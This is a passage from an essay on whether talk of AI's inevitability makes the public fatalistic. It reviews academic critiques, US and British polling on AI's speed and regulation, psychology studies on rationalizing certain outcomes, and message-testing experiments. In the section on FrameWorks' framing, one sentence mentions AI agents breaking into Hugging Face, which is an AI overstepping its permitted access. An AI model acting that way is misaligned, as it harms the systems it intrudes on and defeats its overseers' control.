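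- **Marc Andreessen's** *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* promises abundance through technology and free markets, unless regulators and pessimists get in the way.
- **The Distributed AI Research Institute**, founded by Timnit Gebru, expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless the communities it affects gain power over research.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each camp treats the future as predetermined unless people adopt its remedy. They call all three positions deterministic, including that of Gebru's institute, which openly rejects the idea that AI is inevitable.

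This stretches the word too far. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist, because someone can still operate. Strong determinism allows no way to avoid the predicted outcome. The comparison is more useful as a criticism of how few options each camp offers. A conditional prediction can still make people fatalistic if they think its condition will never be met. For example, a reader who accepts the warning about superintelligence but doubts that countries will ever agree on an off switch may conclude that nothing else is worth trying.

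One text per camp also can't show how its members usually talk. Government documents provide more direct evidence of inevitability claims. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach (2022), who found that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive, though their goals for it differ. Bernie Sanders also took AI's arrival as given in his video about AI and jobs.

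Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in regulation. They criticise a 2023 American executive order that imposed duties on companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations, because it assumed that more computing means more danger. The amount of computing may be a poor way to identify dangerous models, but a government that sets a limit is acting as though its choices matter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge they don't know how the camps' ideas reach policymakers.

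### The "manufacture of inevitability"

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the belief that superintelligence is inevitable serves the people who build AI. His December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which executives predict superhuman AI and journalists report each new model as a step towards it. The prediction then attracts money and researchers, much as van Lente described, while governments put off regulation for fear of holding back their own industry.

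On this account, warnings of catastrophe help the companies as much as promises do. If superintelligence is both unavoidable and dangerous, the public seems to need responsible people to build it, and the companies can present themselves as those people. O'Sullivan also objects to the term "alignment", which refers to the problem of making AI do what people want, because using it assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political.

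O'Sullivan also makes a version of Charles Platt's complaint that for decades forecasters have put human-level AI five to twenty years away. The complaint fits 2026 less well, because some forecasters now expect human-level AI in 2027.

The essay shows that companies can benefit from describing AI's development as inevitable, but this doesn't prove that their leaders describe it that way for that reason. Some of those leaders have also changed their message since the essay appeared. Amodei now says that people can choose how fast AI develops, but not where it leads.

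Public discussion is not uniformly fatalistic either. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) drew on public discourse, journalism and interviews with people who develop and deploy AI. It identified three main debates, and whether to slow down or speed up was central to one of them. The other two were about how people make AI and what sort of mind, if any, it has. People who argue about the speed of AI development must think it is at least partly within human control.

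O'Sullivan claims that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. Their three experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about either AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

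This is good evidence that reading a few headlines does not produce a distraction effect among the public. Politicians may respond differently, because a parliament has time to pass only a limited number of laws. O'Sullivan argues that governments focus on speculative future systems, but one of his main examples is the executive order that Trump had revoked eleven months earlier.

### "Too fast", "likely" and "cannot be stopped"

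Polls about AI's future measure several different beliefs. People who say AI is developing too fast are judging its speed, while people who say superhuman AI is likely are making a forecast. Neither view implies that the outcome is inevitable. Similarly, someone can oppose a new motorway through the local woods and think it will probably be built, but still believe a campaign could stop it.

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, and its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports their answers about speed. YouGov asked about speed twice for the Economist in the spring and published the results in *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) and *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026). RealClearPolling's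 *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a January Fox News poll of voters. The British figure comes from Diffusion's survey.

| Poll | When | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, Britain | December 2025 | 65% | not given | 2% |
| Fox News, from RealClearPolling | January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
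| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | not given |

The American polls may differ more because they offered different answers than because people changed their minds. In Pew's survey, 16% said they were not sure, and 75% of the rest thought AI was advancing too quickly, a larger share than in either YouGov poll. In YouGov's early May poll, the three answers add up to 100%, so nobody is recorded as unsure.

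Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted from 19 to 23 March, found that 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. The question measured surprise, and some of those respondents may have been pleased by the pace.

In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues reported that the median American in 2023 expected AGI within two years. AI researchers gave far later dates, although the survey's respondents may have had a less demanding idea of AGI. In the same year, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than people. Since about half expected AGI within two years, some people must have held both views.

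People can expect clever machines without expecting a singularity. Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a Yahoo and YouGov survey in which most Americans thought AI would surpass ordinary people's abilities. Yet according to YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), only 19% expected AI to affect their own lives a great deal, while 33% expected some effect, 26% a little and 12% none. People who expect only a little effect are unlikely to believe that history is about to become unrecognisable.

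None of these results shows whether people think AI can be stopped. A survey of 2,000 American adults by the commercial pollster Talker Research (2026) comes closer. In it, 46% said that AI is everywhere and nearly impossible to escape. Some of the 1,741 voters surveyed in February 2026 for Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* complained that search engines and other products forced AI on them. In August 2024, Pew found that 59% of adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives.

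These beliefs are about what one person can avoid. Hardly anyone can live without electricity, but people still expect governments to regulate power stations. Researchers could ask directly whether the world's governments could prevent superhuman AI if they wanted to, and then whether they will. Someone who answers "they could, but they won't" is pessimistic about politics and not a technological determinist.

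### What people want governments to do

Large majorities want more regulation. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 74% said that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 citizens, surveyed from 17 February to 20 March, thought the government had done too little. Only 8% thought it had done too much. Democrats were keener on regulation than Republicans, but 53% of Republicans also thought the government had done too little, as did 43% of people who expected AI's effects to be very positive.

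Democrats and Republicans have continued to support strict regulation of AI even as their confidence in it has changed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that Democrats had more confidence than Republicans in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest, but that by August 2026 Republicans had more. That August, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation.

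It is easy to support regulation when a poll doesn't mention its downsides. Diffusion asked British adults to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six issues. On the four with the clearest results, people chose safety by between three to one and seven to one, so most still favoured it at least when the question stated a trade-off. They were nearly evenly split on the other two, digital identity and sharing health records with technology companies to improve services.

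People who want AI developed more slowly don't necessarily want development to stop. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Only 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, while 49.5% disagreed. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether it would be irresponsible not to create AI. They had just read a description of AI that included film recommendations and apps that recognise faces in photographs, so even someone who opposed superintelligence could easily have disagreed that creating AI is wrong.

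Americans' views of AI have become more negative. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think it does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as in 2023. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 36% to 47% in a year. In Quinnipiac's survey, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44%. Gallup's figure is lower partly because its survey let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did.

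### How people react to outcomes they think are certain

Psychologists have studied whether people come to like an outcome because they expect it. Before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay, María Jiménez and John Jost gave people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). Democrats and Republicans alike rated a candidate as more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, even if he belonged to the other party. People who supported neither party didn't adjust their views. An experiment on students facing higher tuition fees gave similar results.

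People can find an unwelcome outcome easier to live with if they see something good in it. Kay and colleagues call this rationalisation. Only people who care about the outcome need this comfort. If people respond to AI in the same way, telling those who are worried that AI is certain to come could make them like it more.

People can accept a change when told it is certain, but resist it when told it is only very likely. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people about a plan to lower speed limits. Those who read that the change would definitely happen viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, while those who read that it was very likely but might still fail viewed it less favourably.

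Laurin later studied real events for *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). People thought better of San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property just after it took effect than just before. When Ontario banned smoking on restaurant patios and in playgrounds, smokers began to remember having smoked less in those places. Americans, including those who disliked Donald Trump, viewed him more favourably just after his inauguration than in the days before it. In each case people already knew the change was coming, so the shift came from living with it rather than expecting it.

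Public opinion of AI has become more hostile, even though about half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. The studies above suggest that people would instead warm to AI as it became part of daily life. Perhaps people don't regard AI's future as settled, and talk of inevitability may be provoking them, as talk of a very likely speed limit did. Or they may rationalise a little but worry much more about their jobs, since 79% of Gallup's respondents expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country.

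The comparison is imperfect because a speed limit has a date and a number, while "superintelligence is coming" could mean almost anything. The psychologists also measured how people felt about an outcome, which is different from fatalism, since a fatalist can hate what is coming and still do nothing about it.

### Testing messages about AI

The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Washington, ran the largest set of experiments on how to talk about AI's social effects. For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), it studied 8,255 Americans between 2022 and 2024. It found that many people see AI as an independent force opposed to humans, which makes it hard to notice the people who design and use it. FrameWorks looked for messages that would draw attention to those people.

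Most of the participants (7,867) took part in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read one short message or none. Readers had to spend at least 30 seconds on the message before answering questions, and FrameWorks Institute converted the answers to a 100-point scale.

One message described the people who choose the data, design the system and interpret its results. Another added that these people's biases affect what AI does. Belief that AI doesn't need humans was 4.4% and 6.2% lower among people who read these messages than among those who read nothing, though only one difference was statistically significant. Agreement that biased AI causes harm rose by 6.5% with a message comparing AI to an echo of powerful people's interests. The plain version of the echo metaphor had an effect of only 1.75%.

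These effects are small, and some may be due to chance. The last experiment compared each of 14 messages with no message on at least five sets of questions, which makes at least 70 comparisons. At the 5% threshold FrameWorks used, an average of 3.5 out of 70 would look significant even if no message had any effect.

FrameWorks also asked whether society could realistically reduce bias in AI, which is close to asking whether people feel able to change AI's course. However, its published charts cover beliefs about bias and human involvement, but not answers to this question or support for regulation. They therefore don't show whether seeing the humans behind AI makes people more willing to act.

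The interviews and focus groups are more suggestive. FrameWorks told participants that AI finds patterns in large amounts of data and isn't conscious the way humans are. Some who had talked about AI taking over society then began to describe it as a technology people can control. But the focus groups had only 36 members, and people who have just read a researcher's definition may feel they should agree with it.

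A reassuring message may also be inaccurate. A machine doesn't have to be conscious to do something its makers didn't intend, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. "Identifying patterns" is an incomplete description of systems that now write most of the code at some companies. FrameWorks' definition suits its aim of drawing attention to bias and discrimination, but it shouldn't be used to persuade people that every fear about losing control is a misunderstanding.

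Diffusion tested five policy messages in Britain by asking listeners to rate them moment by moment. The most persuasive ones named who was responsible, what was at stake and what should happen next. Hopeful messages with no named actor or concrete plan did well at first, but people thought less of them on reflection. This fits Stone's complaint about the flood metaphor, though the messages differed in so many ways that it is unclear which difference mattered.

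None of these experiments isolates the effect of telling people that an AI future is inevitable. Hoes and Gilardi varied which of AI's effects people read about, and FrameWorks and Diffusion varied how they explained problems and solutions. To test the fatalism thesis, researchers could give everyone the same forecast of superhuman AI by 2035, then tell one group that it will happen whatever governments decide and another that governments could still prevent it. They would then invite everyone to sign a petition or write to a representative. If fewer people in the first group did so, the thesis would have its first direct support.

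### Whether people have given up

The polls count against the strongest version of the fatalism thesis. After years of hearing that powerful AI is on its way, most Americans and Britons have not come to like the prospect. They think AI is moving too fast and want governments to do more.

But many people who want AI regulated doubt that their government can do it. In Diffusion's British survey, 85% said the country needs stronger laws on AI, while 80% distrusted the government's ability to control the technology. In the Fox News poll, 36% of American voters were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023. This is a kind of fatalism, although much of it seems to be about politicians. Diffusion's focus groups suspected that ministers listen too much to the industry. One participant, a policy researcher, said that giving up on rules because of this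 "would be surrender".

People's behavior is better evidence than their poll answers. In Britain, supporters of AI regulation are more likely to vote than its opponents and are more politically active in general. The fatalism thesis predicts the opposite. Age may explain part of the difference, because people over 55 are the most worried about AI and older people vote more whatever the issue.

Local opposition to data centres is a clearer case. In Quinnipiac's survey, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Annenberg found 49% opposed and 21% in favour, but it allowed a neutral answer, which 30% chose. In both surveys, about seven in ten of the people who took a side were opposed. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. Morgan Stanley analysts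 called public opposition an emerging "binding constraint" on construction.

When Quinnipiac's survey asked these opponents for their reasons, 72% mentioned electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Most are not trying to prevent superintelligence. A resident could also help to defeat a data centre and still believe that nobody can stop AI, because the company can try another town. Still, these opponents are turning up to planning meetings even though executives have been describing AI's growth as unstoppable, so such talk has not paralysed them.

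National politics offers fewer such opportunities. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, the highest share for any area. Voters who want slower AI but see little difference between the candidates can't express that preference at an election. They might look fatalistic in the results even if they would vote for a slowdown given the chance.
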